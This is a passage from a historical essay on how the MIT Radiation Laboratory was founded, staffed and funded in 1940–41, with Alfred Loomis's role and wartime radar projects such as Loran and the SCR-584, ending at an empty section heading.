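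The committee's first four members met on 14 July 1940: Loomis; Edward Bowles of MIT, who became its secretary; Hugh Willis, the research director of Sperry; and Ralph Bown, who directed radio and television research at Bell. Loomis and Sperry were already sponsoring Bowles's radar group at MIT. Men from RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse joined the committee over the following months, and Ernest Lawrence joined early in October, after Bush urgently summoned him.

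The committee spent its first two months learning what the Army and Navy had done in secret and looking for a strong source of microwaves. Apart from the klystron, the only American tube that looked promising was the resnatron, which the University of California was developing. It produced pulses of about a kilowatt at a wavelength of 45 centimetres, far more power than the klystron gave. The committee expected further work to shorten the wavelength, but saw little prospect of reaching 10 centimetres, a wavelength the magnetron had already achieved.

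### Bolling Field, Bell or MIT?

The NDRC originally planned to send contracts to scientists at their own universities, where the work would disrupt teaching and other research as little as possible. Radar did not suit this plan because it required many kinds of specialists working together with easy access to an airfield. Britain had very successfully put its radar physicists, many of them from universities, into large central laboratories. In the first half of October, Edward Bowen of the Tizard Mission described the British system to Loomis's committee at meetings in Cambridge, New York and Tuxedo Park. Everyone agreed that the United States should have a similar laboratory under civilian direction.

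The first plan was to house the work at Bolling Field, a military airfield in Washington, where the Army would build a large heated hangar with laboratories attached. Preparations ran late, and then someone pointed out that, unlike Bush's aeronautics committee, the NDRC could not legally run its own laboratories. The order that created it only allowed it to pay others for research.

This rule did not exclude Bolling Field, since an outside institution could have run a laboratory there under contract. Baxter writes that the NDRC considered asking the Carnegie Institution to run the laboratory, either at the airfield or at Carnegie's own Department of Terrestrial Magnetism. Under the rule, the committee needed a host with staff, buildings and administrators. An institution that already had all three could start sooner than one waiting for a hangar.

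Jewett proposed Bell Laboratories as the site. According to *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, he argued that Bell had managed similar research during the First World War. He could also have pointed out that Bell had been working on radar since 1937 and had just tested the magnetron. Bush, Loomis and Bowles wanted an academic site. The NDRC expected the government to need companies like Bell for production, and thought a university could more easily assemble a group of academic scientists. Some physicists also disliked working for companies, as David Webster had while at Stanford.

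Baxter gives three reasons for choosing MIT. It was near the sea, which the British considered important, and it could get the space it needed at Boston's airport. It also had nearly twenty people already working on microwaves.

The decision took little more than a week:

- On 16 October, Bush, Jewett, Loomis and Bowles agreed that MIT was a better prospect than Bolling Field. Jewett had evidently given up on Bell by then.
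- On 17 October, Compton arrived in Washington and heard the proposal. He was reluctant, because he worried about the effect on the campus, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains in its history of the project. The others persuaded him, and he telephoned MIT to ask whether it had enough space.
- On 18 October, the Microwave Committee voted unanimously for MIT at a meeting that Bush, Compton and senior Army and Navy officers attended.
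- On 25 October, the NDRC approved the new laboratory, along with five contracts for companies to develop the parts of its first radar.

MIT did not wait for a signed contract, which came only on 5 February 1941.

### The first weeks

The new laboratory needed physicists, but its founders could not tell recruits what they would be working on. The NDRC report suggests that Lawrence was perhaps the only member of the committee who could easily have persuaded colleagues to join a project without knowing the details. He had a Nobel Prize, and his former students were running cyclotrons all over the country.

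Most of the early recruits were nuclear physicists rather than radio engineers. Alvarez, one of them, recalled that the Tizard Mission had advised this because nuclear physicists had adapted more quickly to the new methods in Britain. Those who had built cyclotrons also already had experience with high-frequency equipment.

Lawrence did not want to direct the laboratory and recruited Lee DuBridge, a dean and chair of the physics department at the University of Rochester. Lawrence then visited colleagues at Harvard, Princeton and other eastern universities, while DuBridge went to Indiana to sound out a group of midwestern physicists meeting for a seminar.

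A conference on applied nuclear physics brought some 600 physicists to MIT at the end of October, which made recruiting much easier. Loomis and Bowles arranged laboratory visits and seminars on microwaves. On 30 October, Loomis and Compton gave a lunch at the Algonquin Club in Boston for about two dozen recruits, who had to sign secrecy agreements before they learned what the laboratory was for. Isidor Rabi of Columbia joined within weeks and brought some of his students. Alvarez and Edwin McMillan came from the Berkeley laboratory.

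The founders named the MIT laboratory the Radiation Laboratory, like Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley, so that outsiders would think it studied nuclear physics. The arrival of so many nuclear physicists made this believable. The cover story also made the laboratory seem harmless, because few people expected nuclear physics to affect the war. *MIT Radiation Laboratory* credits Loomis with the name, but the NDRC report says the members chose it themselves.

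The staff held their first general meeting on Monday, 11 November. (Baxter has research beginning on the 10th, a Sunday.) At this meeting and another the next day, they divided the work among seven technical sections. Five of these covered the main parts of a pulsed radar:

- the modulator, which switches the transmitter on for each pulse;
- the transmitter tube;
- the antenna;
- the receiver;
- the cathode-ray tube, which displays the echoes.

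The other two sections worked on microwave theory and klystrons. An eighth section was responsible for making the parts work together, including those the companies were supplying. Rabi compared how people picked their sections to choosing sides for a baseball game.

About 25 people began work in November, and by mid-December there were about 30 physicists. They had roughly 10,000 square feet in one of MIT's main buildings and a wooden laboratory on the roof of another. The plans allowed for a staff of 50, including mechanics and secretaries. Some members thought they would finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and then disband. Instead, the staff had grown to almost 3,900 by late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics' *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991*.

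### What came from Tuxedo Park?

People were the most useful thing the new laboratory got from Tuxedo Park. The NDRC report mentions several members of MIT's electrical engineering department who had worked at Tuxedo Park over the summer and transferred to the Radiation Laboratory in November, which brought them back to their own campus. Loomis also had a few scientists and engineers who worked at Tuxedo Park all year, and Alvarez met some of them at MIT. Neither account gives the total, but the Tuxedo Park group was probably a minority even of the first 25.

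They knew how to generate microwaves with a klystron, send them out and detect the echoes, which few other Americans had done. But some of this experience was MIT's own. In 1936 Wilmer Barrow of MIT discovered that microwaves could travel along hollow metal pipes and that a pipe with its end flared into a horn worked as an antenna. (George Southworth of Bell discovered this independently.) Bowles's group had also built a crude aircraft detector for Sperry, with one horn to transmit and two to receive, mounted on the base of a searchlight. Loomis gave the group more money and a place to build and test a better set, but it would have known a good deal about microwaves without him.

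Little equipment seems to have moved from Tuxedo Park to MIT. Alvarez mentions only the klystron radar, which Loomis showed to the new laboratory's founders and which the laboratory then scrapped. The laboratory's first parts came from industry.

The Radiation Laboratory's first project was a pulsed radar for night fighters, using the magnetron at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres. Its design did not come from Tuxedo Park either. Loomis's last set had transmitted continuously at 8.6 centimetres, with a klystron as its source. Bowen drew a diagram of the new radar's parts and wrote the specifications, based on his experience with the Royal Air Force. Companies then received orders for a few each of the magnetron, the pulser (or modulator), the antenna, the receiver and the display. One section kept working on the klystron, but mainly for receivers.

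The laboratory also inherited Loomis himself, with his knowledge of microwaves and his contacts among scientists and manufacturers. At Tower House he had chosen the projects, hired the staff and paid the bills. Now DuBridge ran the laboratory, MIT employed the staff and kept the accounts, and the NDRC had to approve the contracts, so Loomis could no longer spend as he liked. He set general policy, with his committee acting as a kind of board of directors, and supervised far more people than he had ever employed.

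The Tuxedo Park laboratory never reopened. Loomis's son Farney kept the name Loomis Laboratory for his own laboratory, which he closed when he joined the faculty of Brandeis University.

### Conflicts of interest

Loomis had been a trustee of MIT for about nine years when he helped choose it as the new site for the work. According to SNAC's *Loomis, Alfred L. (Alfred Lee), 1887-1975*, an entry in an online directory of archives, he belonged to the MIT Corporation, the institute's governing body, from 1931 until he died in 1975. The entry repeats the doubtful claim that his Yale degree was in physics, so its other details need checking, but these dates seem sound. A list that MIT published for 1933–34 includes Loomis, separately from the members with fixed terms, and the NDRC report confirms that he was a trustee in 1940.

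Loomis's private gifts had also improved MIT's chances. One of the three reasons Baxter gives for choosing MIT is its group of microwave researchers, and Loomis had been helping to pay for microwave research there since 1939. He can't have been planning to win a contract from the NDRC, which did not yet exist, but he later took part in the decision to award MIT public money.

All four men who agreed on MIT on 16 October had divided loyalties. Bush was a former vice-president of MIT, Loomis was a trustee and Bowles was a professor there, while Jewett had wanted the laboratory for his own company. *MIT Radiation Laboratory* mentions that "independent surveys" by Bush and by the Microwave Committee both favoured MIT, but the people behind them were hardly independent of MIT.

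Choosing another host would not have removed the problem. Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution, and Loomis was one of its trustees. If Bissell is right that Carnegie gave $10,000 to Tuxedo Park, that grant raises a similar question. Bell had Jewett on the NDRC and Bown on the Microwave Committee. American microwave research was such a small field that most people who knew enough to choose a site worked for one of the candidates or helped govern it.

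Compton withdrew from the formal decision as a precaution. This was probably the NDRC's vote on 25 October, since he was a member of that committee. By then he had agreed to host the laboratory, asked MIT about space and attended the meeting at which the Microwave Committee voted for it, so his withdrawal can have made little difference. His reluctance is better evidence that he was not simply trying to win a large contract for MIT. The official accounts of the decision do not mention Loomis declaring an interest or abstaining.

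The companies had a more direct interest, because the five with men on the committee also supplied the parts for the first radar it planned. Lawrence's university benefited too. On 1 November, about a month after he joined the committee, the NDRC followed its recommendation and gave the University of California a contract to improve the resnatron, a rival of the magnetron. This was the NDRC's first microwave contract, and it came almost four weeks after Bell had tested the British magnetron.

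Including the companies made practical sense. Their men knew which firm could make which part, and the committee wanted parts ready when the physicists arrived. Without them, the committee would have had to ask the same firms for advice.

Several rules limited what members' employers could gain:

- The Microwave Committee could only recommend contracts. The NDRC, which included an Army and a Navy representative, had to approve them.
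- Research contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a share of its overheads, which left less room for profit than a fixed price.
- The government owned the patents on the Radiation Laboratory's inventions.
- The Army and Navy, not Loomis's committee, placed the orders for large-scale production.

*MIT Radiation Laboratory* describes the rules on costs and patents under the OSRD, which absorbed the NDRC in June 1941, so some of them may not have applied to the first contracts. The rules also did nothing about the advantage a firm gained by working on a new device before its competitors. By mid-1941, the Army had ordered night-fighter radars from Western Electric, which belonged to the same group as Bell.

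The five original firms had a head start, but firms without a seat on the committee could win large orders too. That summer the Navy chose the Raytheon Manufacturing Company to build a ship radar based on the laboratory's work, and the set became one of the most widely used of the war. By 1945 Loomis's division had placed contracts with 39 industrial companies.

The only recorded objections to MIT from October 1940 are Jewett's argument for Bell and Compton's worries about the campus. Neither man seems to have complained about conflicts of interest. However, the official histories were unlikely to include such complaints, because Baxter wrote his for the agency that Bush directed, and Loomis himself oversaw the NDRC's report on radar.

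## Who paid for the work, and when did Congress decide?

Loomis paid for the Tuxedo Park laboratory, perhaps with some outside help, and the federal government paid for the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. The government's first money came from an emergency fund that Congress gave President Roosevelt in June 1940 without mentioning radar. Congress did not vote money for the new research agency itself until the second half of 1941, when the Radiation Laboratory had been running for at least seven months. Because that vote came late, MIT and the philanthropist John D. Rockefeller Jr. promised up to $1 million to keep the laboratory's scientists on the payroll.

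| Date | Sum | Source and purpose | Paid or promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1939 to November 1940 | Unknown | Loomis, for radar at Tuxedo Park and MIT | Paid |
| 13 June 1940 | $66 million, plus authority to sign contracts for another $66 million | Congress, for the President's emergency fund | Appropriated |
| July 1940 | $6.5 million, after a request for $10 million | The emergency fund, for the whole NDRC | Allocated; the NDRC spent about $6 million in its first year |
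| 25 October 1940 | $455,000 | The NDRC, for the Radiation Laboratory | Approved; contract signed on 5 February 1941 |
| 1941 | $500,000 | MIT, for key salaries | Underwritten |
| 1941 | $500,000 | Rockefeller, for more salaries | Underwritten; never needed |
| July 1941 to June 1942 | About $40 million | The government, for research under the OSRD | Spent |
| 1940 to 1945 | $106.8 million | The government, for the Radiation Laboratory | Total value of its contracts |

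### What Loomis spent

The total Loomis spent on radar is not known. He paid for klystrons and the Doppler set and covered part of the cost of Bowles's group at MIT. The Carnegie Institution may have contributed $10,000.

As a rough guess, ten people working on radar for a year and a half at an average of $4,000 a year would have earned $60,000. If equipment and gifts to MIT cost as much again, the total would be $120,000, about a quarter of the Radiation Laboratory's first budget. The real figure could easily be half or double that. It would still have been a large sum for microwave research at the time, since a Navy bureau had complained in 1935 about spending $21,000 over four years.

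### The President's emergency fund

At a breakfast meeting in June 1940, Bush suggested that the NDRC might spend $5 million in its first year, which some of those present thought very high. By 8 July he was asking the Bureau of the Budget, which managed spending for the President, for $10 million, and he got $6.5 million.

The Military Appropriation Act, 1941 fits Baxter's description of the source of this money, though he does not name it. It became law on 13 June 1940, the day after Roosevelt approved Bush's proposal. The act gave the President $66 million for emergencies affecting national security and defence, and "for each and every purpose connected therewith" (U.S. Congress, 1940). It also let him sign contracts for another $66 million, which Congress would have to fund later.

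The act gave examples of what the fund could pay for, including anything covered by the Army's appropriations, equipment for private factories, training for civilian workers and supplies of scarce materials. It did not mention radar, universities or a civilian research committee. The NDRC's $6.5 million was about a tenth of the cash in the fund. Other agencies drew on the fund for very different purposes. According to a 1941 appropriation act, the State Department had used it for duties under a new defence law.

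Congress attached few conditions. Agencies spending the money did not have to follow the usual law on advertising for bids, which must have made it easier to choose contractors quickly. The fund stayed open for two years, until 30 June 1942, and the President had to report all the spending to Congress by that date, so members might not see how he had used the money until the work was finished.

The Army's ordinary appropriations in the same act came with much tighter rules. The Air Corps could hire no more than four consulting engineers for its experimental stations, each for at most fifty days at up to $50 a day, and could pay them no more than $10,000 in total. The Ordnance Department had the same limit on consulting engineers, and the Chemical Warfare Service could pay part-time scientists no more than $20 a day. The Army could still buy research from companies, but these rules would have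 made it hard to hire dozens of university physicists directly.

The act also weakens Conant's claim that the government could not prepare openly for war. Congress publicly voted about $266 million for the Air Corps and $302 million for Army ordnance, and both sums could pay for experimental work as well as weapons. By June 1940 Congress was willing to spend heavily on defence, but had not yet considered paying civilian scientists to choose and develop new weapons.

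### Bush's "end run"

Bush also needed legal authority to sign contracts. In May he had asked a colleague to draft an act of Congress that would have let the new committee hire universities, companies and individuals. But passing it would have taken time, and Bush preferred to work directly under Roosevelt. He later said that nobody could get anything done in Washington "unless you organized under the wing of the President".

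The government solved this problem by briefly reviving the Council of National Defense, a long-inactive group of six Cabinet secretaries that Congress had created in 1916. *National Defense Research Committee*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes the revival, drawing on the administrative history by the NDRC's secretary, Irvin Stewart. On 27 June 1940 Roosevelt approved the council's order establishing the NDRC. The committee could now approve research contracts and pay for them from the emergency fund, without a statute or an appropriation of its own.

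In his 1970 memoir, Bush called the creation of the NDRC "an end run, a grab". He admitted that he and a few colleagues had gone around the usual authorities to get control of the money and the power to develop new weapons.

The remark is an admission that Bush avoided the normal process, but it does not mean he spent money without any permission from Congress. Normally, the technical bureaus of the Army and Navy chose new weapons projects and asked Congress for the money. Bush bypassed both the bureaus and the usual budget requests, with the support of the President and senior officers, including General Marshall.

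Bush, Compton, Conant and Jewett used Roosevelt's authority because they thought it was the only way to start quickly, not because they favoured a powerful presidency. All four were Republicans who worried about the growth of federal power, and Bush greatly admired Herbert Hoover.

### Starting work without a contract

The NDRC approved $455,000 for the Radiation Laboratory on 25 October 1940. This was about two-fifths of what the Rockefeller Foundation had given for Lawrence's cyclotron that spring. It came to $9,100 for each of the 50 planned staff, including equipment and other costs.

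MIT signed the contract on 5 February 1941, more than three months later. By then the laboratory was already building its first radar. If the government had changed its mind before February, MIT might have had trouble recovering its costs.

On 29 August 1940 the NDRC had approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions, which also agreed to start before anyone had drawn up the documents, so Loomis's project was not getting special treatment. Universities evidently trusted Bush's committee to pay. The arrangement let scientists begin in the autumn without waiting for the paperwork, but it moved the financial risk from the government to the universities.

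The laboratory still needed private cash after the contract was signed. Under a contract that reimburses costs, the university may have to pay its staff and suppliers before it can recover the money, so a laboratory that grows quickly can run short even when the government intends to pay every bill. According to the historian Robert Buderi, MIT underwrote the laboratory's expenses until mid-1941 because federal support could not keep up with its hiring and purchases.

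Other private institutions helped the NDRC in kind. The Carnegie Institution let it use its Washington headquarters, so Bush did not have to find offices in a crowded city. The OSRD later took over much of the building. According to Carnegie Science, workers partitioned the rotunda into office cubicles, and Bush used the panelled boardroom as his office.

### The gap in 1941

By mid-1941 the NDRC's legal powers had become too narrow for its work. It could pay for research, but not for the engineering needed to turn a laboratory device into one a factory could produce. The Army and Navy were slow to do that engineering. Nobody had enough authority to coordinate the NDRC's research with the services' own, and there was no similar programme for military medicine.

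On 28 June 1941, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 8807, which created the OSRD in the Executive Office of the President, with Bush as director. According to the National Archives' Prologue Magazine, the new agency could sign contracts with companies, individuals and scientific organisations. The NDRC became part of the OSRD and could now only recommend contracts to Bush. The OSRD was also to receive appropriations directly from Congress instead of depending on the President's emergency fund.

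The government's new fiscal year began on 1 July, three days after Roosevelt signed the order, but Congress was late in passing the appropriation acts. The NDRC had spent about $6 million of its original $6.5 million, so it had little left to cover the delay. Congress had made the emergency fund available for another year, and Roosevelt could in principle have given Bush more of it. The histories do not record whether Bush asked him to, or whether the fund still had enough money.

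Baxter describes a temporary emergency in July 1941. The executive committee of MIT's trustees agreed to underwrite up to $500,000 in salaries for the laboratory's key men. When it seemed this might not be enough, Compton went to Rockefeller, who personally agreed to underwrite another $500,000. Money from Congress arrived soon afterwards, and Baxter writes that it was plentiful from then on.

Other accounts give slightly different terms. According to one, which cites *Radar in World War II* by the Radiation Laboratory's historian, Henry Guerlac, Rockefeller pledged up to $500,000 for the salaries of technical staff until June 1942. He wanted to remain anonymous, and the laboratory never needed his money. In Buderi's account, MIT supported the laboratory's expenses in general, not just key salaries, and did so before July.

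These accounts are compatible if MIT faced two separate problems. From late 1940 it had to cover bills while contracts and payments lagged behind the laboratory's growth. In July 1941 there was also a risk that no new federal money would be available to reimburse it. Baxter describes only the second problem, which may be why he makes the difficulty sound so brief.

The June 1942 date also makes sense, because that was the end of the fiscal year for which Congress had not yet voted the money. Rockefeller was apparently offering protection for the whole year, although Baxter expected readers to think the delay was short. At an assumed salary of $4,000, Rockefeller's $500,000 would have paid 125 scientists for a year.

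MIT took a larger risk than Rockefeller because it employed the scientists and its promise came first. Half a million dollars was a lot for the institute, whose academic budget was still only $4.7 million in 1946–47. It is unclear how much of its own money MIT had to spend while it waited, or whether the government repaid all of it. Rockefeller paid nothing in the end, but his pledge let MIT go on employing people without risking more than its trustees had agreed to lose.

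### Federal money after 1941

Once the OSRD had its own appropriations, its spending grew quickly. Research cost about $6 million in the NDRC's first year and roughly $40 million in the second. In the third year Congress appropriated over $140 million for the OSRD as a whole, and the Army and Navy transferred more for particular projects. Baxter thought the agency was always shorter of scientists than of money.

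The Radiation Laboratory's contracts eventually totaled $106.8 million, about 235 times its first budget. *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the agency's total budget for 1941 to 1946 as $536 million, so the laboratory's contracts were worth about a fifth of that. The laboratory's money came from the emergency fund, appropriations to the OSRD, and the Army and Navy. The contract total excludes the much larger cost of manufacturing the radars, which the services paid separately.

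Private organisations still did some of the work, but with government money. In 1941, for example, Research Corporation, a private foundation that supported science with income from patents, set up the Research Construction Company, which made small numbers of experimental radars and parts in a building near the laboratory. Research Corporation's *Research Corp, MIT Aided WWII Microwave Projects* (2012) reports that the company produced equipment worth $12 million for the government on a "no-profit and no-loss" basis.

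A private body ran the workshop, but the NDRC paid for it under a separate contract. The workshop was meant to produce a few sets quickly, before a large manufacturer took over. The services could test these sets, or the Radiation Laboratory could take them back to improve them. The foundation contributed its management and gave up any profit, but it did not give the government $12 million, so it would be a mistake to count the value of such equipment as private funding.

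### Did Loomis pay for the Radiation Laboratory?

Some popular accounts credit Loomis with paying for much more of the work than the evidence supports. The Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* (2015) claims he was put in charge of the Radiation Laboratory partly because he was willing to provide "the bulk of the funding".

Loomis cannot have paid half of the laboratory's whole wartime cost. Half of its $106.8 million in contracts would have been $53.4 million, more than Conant's highest estimate of what Loomis made between 1929 and 1934, which is about $50 million. The government's contracts also account for the laboratory's money without a large contribution from him.

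The timing is also wrong, because Loomis took charge of the microwave section in the summer of 1940, before anyone had planned a central laboratory at MIT. He never directed that laboratory. His earlier gifts to microwave research at MIT may have caused the confusion.

HackerNoon's *How the Rad Lab at MIT was more important than Los Alamos* makes the more cautious claim, citing Conant's book, that Loomis used his own money and industry contacts to advance the laboratory's research before government funding was adequate. This is at least possible, since Loomis was rich enough to have paid the first budget of $455,000 himself.

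The part about industry is convincing, because Loomis knew the manufacturers well and could have persuaded them to begin work on radar parts before their contracts were ready, much as universities did. But the NDRC approved the first five contracts for such parts on the same day as the laboratory's budget, so the companies could expect the government to pay them.

There is much less evidence that Loomis used his own money to keep the laboratory running. In Baxter's account of the 1941 funding gap, MIT's trustees and Rockefeller promised to cover salaries. If Loomis had already been supporting the laboratory, Compton would have had less reason to look for another rich man to guarantee $500,000.

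Loomis may still have helped in ways that the official histories left out. He was a trustee of MIT, though Baxter does not say whether he took part in the executive committee's decision. He might also have paid for travel, meals or small purchases, as he had for years at Tuxedo Park. Such help could have saved time in the first weeks, but it would not make him the laboratory's main funder.

Both claims would be nearer the truth if they were about the microwave experiments of 1939 and 1940, before the Radiation Laboratory opened.

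### What had Congress agreed to?

When Loomis began his radar work in 1939, Congress had funded Army and Navy radar research for years but had made no decision about a civilian microwave programme. Loomis was using private money, so he did not need Congress's permission. The first relevant vote came in June 1940, when Congress let Roosevelt choose how to spend $66 million on defence emergencies. Congress did not know that he would use part of the money for microwave radar.

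The executive branch decided to create the NDRC, give it $6.5 million and open a laboratory at MIT. Congress did not vote separately on any of these decisions. It had authorised spending only for defence purposes in general, which included developing a new weapon, and the President still had to account for the money afterwards.

Congress made a more specific decision when it first appropriated money for the OSRD. It had not created the agency by statute, but it now agreed to finance its work and could refuse or reduce the money in later years. It still left most choices between projects to Bush and his colleagues. There is no sign that members voted on the Radiation Laboratory by name in 1941, and secrecy would have made open debate about microwave radar difficult.

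By then the laboratory was employing scientists and building radars, so refusing the money would have meant stopping work in progress, which is harder than declining to start it. Congress still had power over the laboratory's future. Even its short delay in July 1941 led the president of MIT to ask Rockefeller for help.

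## How much did the private start contribute to wartime radar?

The Tuxedo Park laboratory probably brought American microwave radar forward by weeks, or at most a few months. Loomis himself contributed more, above all by proposing the navigation system Loran, but he did so as chairman of a government committee spending public money. The Radiation Laboratory owed most of its success to the British magnetron, its large staff and the companies that built its designs.

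### What the Radiation Laboratory achieved

By July 1945 the Army and Navy had received about $3 billion of radar equipment. The National Defense Research Committee estimated that its scientists had helped develop "very nearly half" of it. Baxter put the share at more than half, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory values the radars that industry built to the Radiation Laboratory's designs at $1.5 billion.

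These figures include equipment that companies and the armed services also helped to develop. *Radar*, an official 1945 account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, gives a slightly lower total of $2.7 billion. The board acknowledged that it was often hard to tell whether a set was mainly the work of a company, the Army, the Navy or an NDRC contractor.

No American microwave radar was in combat use at the end of 1941, just after the United States entered the war. The laboratory's first radar had detected buildings across the Charles River on 4 January that year and tracked a small aircraft out to two and a half miles on 7 February. The closest to combat use was an experimental set in a truck on Deer Island, which began monitoring the entrance to Boston Harbor day and night after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army's SCR-270, which Signal Corps engineers had designed before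 the war, remained the most widely used early-warning radar until the war ended.

The National Defense Research Committee called the end of the laboratory's first project, a radar for night fighters, "disappointing and inconclusive". The aircraft were late, and the British needed the sets less once the German bombing of Britain had eased. Bell Telephone Laboratories turned the design into a successful production radar, the SCR-720, but only in 1943.

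In early 1942 the laboratory's staff adapted leftover night-fighter parts into radar sets for finding submarines, which were sinking ships along the Atlantic coast. They fitted the sets to ten ageing B-18 bombers. On the night of 1 April, one crew detected a submarine at 11 miles and attacked it. The NDRC's report records a sinking, but Baxter mentions only that the crew bombed it. Production then grew, and Philco alone had delivered 4,141 search sets by March 1944.

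MIT Lincoln Laboratory credits airborne search radar with turning the tide against the U-boats. U-boats sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only nine in September and October 1943 combined, when aircraft with such radar destroyed 25 U-boats. These figures don't show how much of the change was due to radar. In his 1968 foreword to Baxter's history, Bush also listed rockets, magnetic detectors, homing torpedoes and depth charges thrown ahead of ships. British aircraft had been hunting submarines with 1.5-metre-wavelength radar since 1940.

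On land, the laboratory's most important radar was the SCR-584, which aimed anti-aircraft guns. It was first used in combat at the Anzio beachhead in Italy, where German jamming had made the older SCR-268 almost useless. It later helped defend London against V-1 flying bombs, together with a gun-aiming computer from Bell and the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell near its target.

Radar also let American bombers attack through cloud, as they did on most of their winter raids in Europe. By the NDRC's own account, such bombing "did not approach visual bombing in accuracy". But it let crews attack when they would otherwise have been grounded.

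### Loran

Loomis's strongest claim is to Loran, short for "long-range navigation". The armed services had asked the NDRC for a way to guide ships and aircraft over long distances. Early in October 1940, Loomis proposed that shore stations send out radio pulses and that navigators find their position from the difference in the pulses' arrival times.

Suppose that station B is 360 kilometres east of station A, and that both send a pulse at the same instant. A ship that is equally far from both stations receives the pulses together. Another ship receives A's pulse 600 microseconds before B's. Radio waves travel 0.3 kilometres in a microsecond, so this ship is

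0.3 × 600 = 180 kilometres

nearer to A than to B. It could be on the line between the stations, 90 kilometres from A and 270 from B. It could also be 270 kilometres due north of A, which is 450 kilometres from B. All the points with the same difference in distance form a curve called a hyperbola, and the ship could be anywhere along it.

A second pair of stations gives the ship's position on the curve. If station C is 144 kilometres west of A, and the ship receives A's pulse 120 microseconds before C's, the ship must be 36 kilometres nearer to A than to C, which puts it on a second hyperbola. The two curves cross 270 kilometres due north of A, where the distance to C is 306 kilometres. They also cross 270 kilometres due south of A, but if the stations are on a coast with the sea to the north, the navigator can rule that point out.

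Navigators used charts with the hyperbolas already drawn in, so they did not have to do this geometry themselves. According to Baxter, they could plot a position in about two minutes. The ship or aircraft only received signals, so it gave off none that an enemy could trace.

The hard part was keeping stations hundreds of miles apart synchronised to within about a microsecond. If one station is a microsecond late, the difference in distance is wrong by 300 metres. This moves the hyperbola by 150 metres on the line between the stations, and by more where neighbouring curves are farther apart.

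According to Alvarez, Loomis solved this problem by making one station the master. Each of the other stations, called slaves, had its own quartz clock, which its operators adjusted if the master's pulses began to arrive early or late. The clock kept the station running correctly if the master's signal faded for a while.

Alvarez traced this arrangement to the Shortt clocks at Tower House, in which a master pendulum in a vacuum controlled a second pendulum in the open air. The connection is plausible because Loomis had already compared his pendulums with Bell's distant quartz oscillators. If Alvarez was right, Loomis's pure research on timekeeping did more for Loran than anything he built for military use.

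Other people turned the proposal into a working system. When the committee ordered the first equipment in December 1940, it had chosen a frequency of about 30 megahertz but had not yet settled how to synchronise the stations. Radio waves at or above that frequency generally pass through the upper atmosphere into space. In the summer of 1941 a group at the Radiation Laboratory under Melville Eastham, the president of the General Radio Company, tried a much lower frequency. The upper atmosphere reflects waves of that frequency back to earth, so they can reach a receiver far beyond the horizon. The tests went so well that the laboratory abandoned the original plan early in 1942.

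The first four Loran stations began regular service along the north-western Atlantic on 1 October 1942. Loran worked up to 700 miles from the stations by day and 1,400 miles by night, with an error of about 1 per cent of the distance. This was as accurate as navigating by the stars, and Loran also worked in cloudy weather. However, the committee had originally wanted an aircraft 500 miles from base to know its position within a quarter of a mile, and a 1 per cent error at that distance is five miles. By the end of the war Loran covered more than half the globe, and British bombers had used a night-time version on about 22,000 sorties.

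The British engineer Robert Dippy proposed a pulse system for navigating by hyperbolas in the late 1930s, before Loomis proposed a similar one. The Royal Air Force used Dippy's system from 1942 under the name Gee. Loomis made his proposal within days of his first long talks with the British mission, which included discussion of long-range navigation. He may have picked up the idea there, although Alvarez treated it as Loomis's own. Loomis did not receive an American patent for a long-range navigation system until 1959. He deserves credit for starting Loran, whether or not he thought of the principle himself.

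### Conical scanning

Baxter also credited Loomis with suggesting conical scanning, which made the SCR-584 so accurate. With an ordinary radar beam, the echo weakens in the same way whichever direction the target moves from the centre, so the operator can tell that the antenna is off target but not which way to turn it.

In conical scanning, the beam points slightly off the dish's axis and spins rapidly around it, tracing out a cone. If the target is on the axis, the echo stays equally strong throughout each turn. If the target is a little above the axis, the echo is strongest when the beam points upwards and weakest half a turn later. The timing of the peak shows the direction of the error, and how much the echo varies shows how large it is. Motors then turn the dish until the echo is steady, so the radar can follow an aircraft automatically.

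The Army's Coast Artillery Board tested a prototype of the SCR-584 in February 1942. It located objects to within 0.06 degrees in direction and 20 yards in distance. At a range of 10 kilometres, 0.06 degrees is an error of about 10 metres. The older SCR-268 was accurate to about one degree. The NDRC put the accuracy of the SCR-584 itself at about a tenth of a degree, ten times better than the SCR-268.

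Conical scanning is less clearly Loomis's invention. Baxter called it his "novel suggestion", but the National Defense Research Committee said only that he had proposed developing the principle. The SCR-268 already used a simpler method called lobe switching, which compares the echoes from beams pointing to either side of the target. Conical scanning makes the same comparison in every direction with a single spinning beam. German engineers added it to their Würzburg radar in 1941, so others could reach the idea without Loomis.

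The suggestion was also only a small part of the work. The Radiation Laboratory's staff had a crude version running by 6 February 1941, and in late May they used a motorised gun turret from General Electric to make a dish follow aircraft automatically. General Electric's engineers then designed the production version. The Army ordered the SCR-584 in April 1942 and received the first one on 15 July 1943.

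### Ground-controlled landing

In the summer of 1941, Alvarez was watching the new gun-laying radar follow an aircraft when he realised that it could also help pilots land in bad weather. If the radar could locate an aircraft accurately enough to shoot it down, someone on the ground could use the same measurements to talk the pilot down to the runway. But when he tried this, the radar kept losing aircraft near the ground and pointing at their reflections instead.

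Loomis invited the discouraged Alvarez to dinner in his Boston hotel suite and told him not to go home until they had a design that would work. Both men contributed ideas, and they settled on a completely different arrangement of antennas. Baxter dates the first successful test to 26 December 1942, at Quonset Point in Rhode Island. By then Bush had made Loomis chairman of a special committee on instrument landing.

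The Army, the Navy and the Royal Air Force did not want the system. According to Alvarez, all three insisted that pilots would never obey landing instructions from someone sitting comfortably on the ground. Loomis still ordered ten sets from a small West Coast radio company. He expected the services to change their minds once they saw the system working, and he wanted sets ready when they did.

At Washington's National Airport, senior officers watched pilots who could not see out land using a system they had not heard of until they were in the air. The services rushed to order several hundred sets. At a Pentagon meeting, they divided the first ten among themselves, until Loomis pointed out that the sets belonged to the NDRC, which ended up keeping one.

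Loomis had also bought clocks and klystrons without waiting for anyone's approval, but this time he was spending NDRC money. The episode is evidence of his good judgement and of how much freedom the government gave its scientific officials.

Alvarez believed that without that dinner there would have been no effective blind-landing system during the war. He was hardly neutral, since he had invented the system and was a close friend of Loomis. But his main point was that he would have dropped the project and gone on to other work, and he was in the best position to know that.

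### Would radar have come much later without Loomis?

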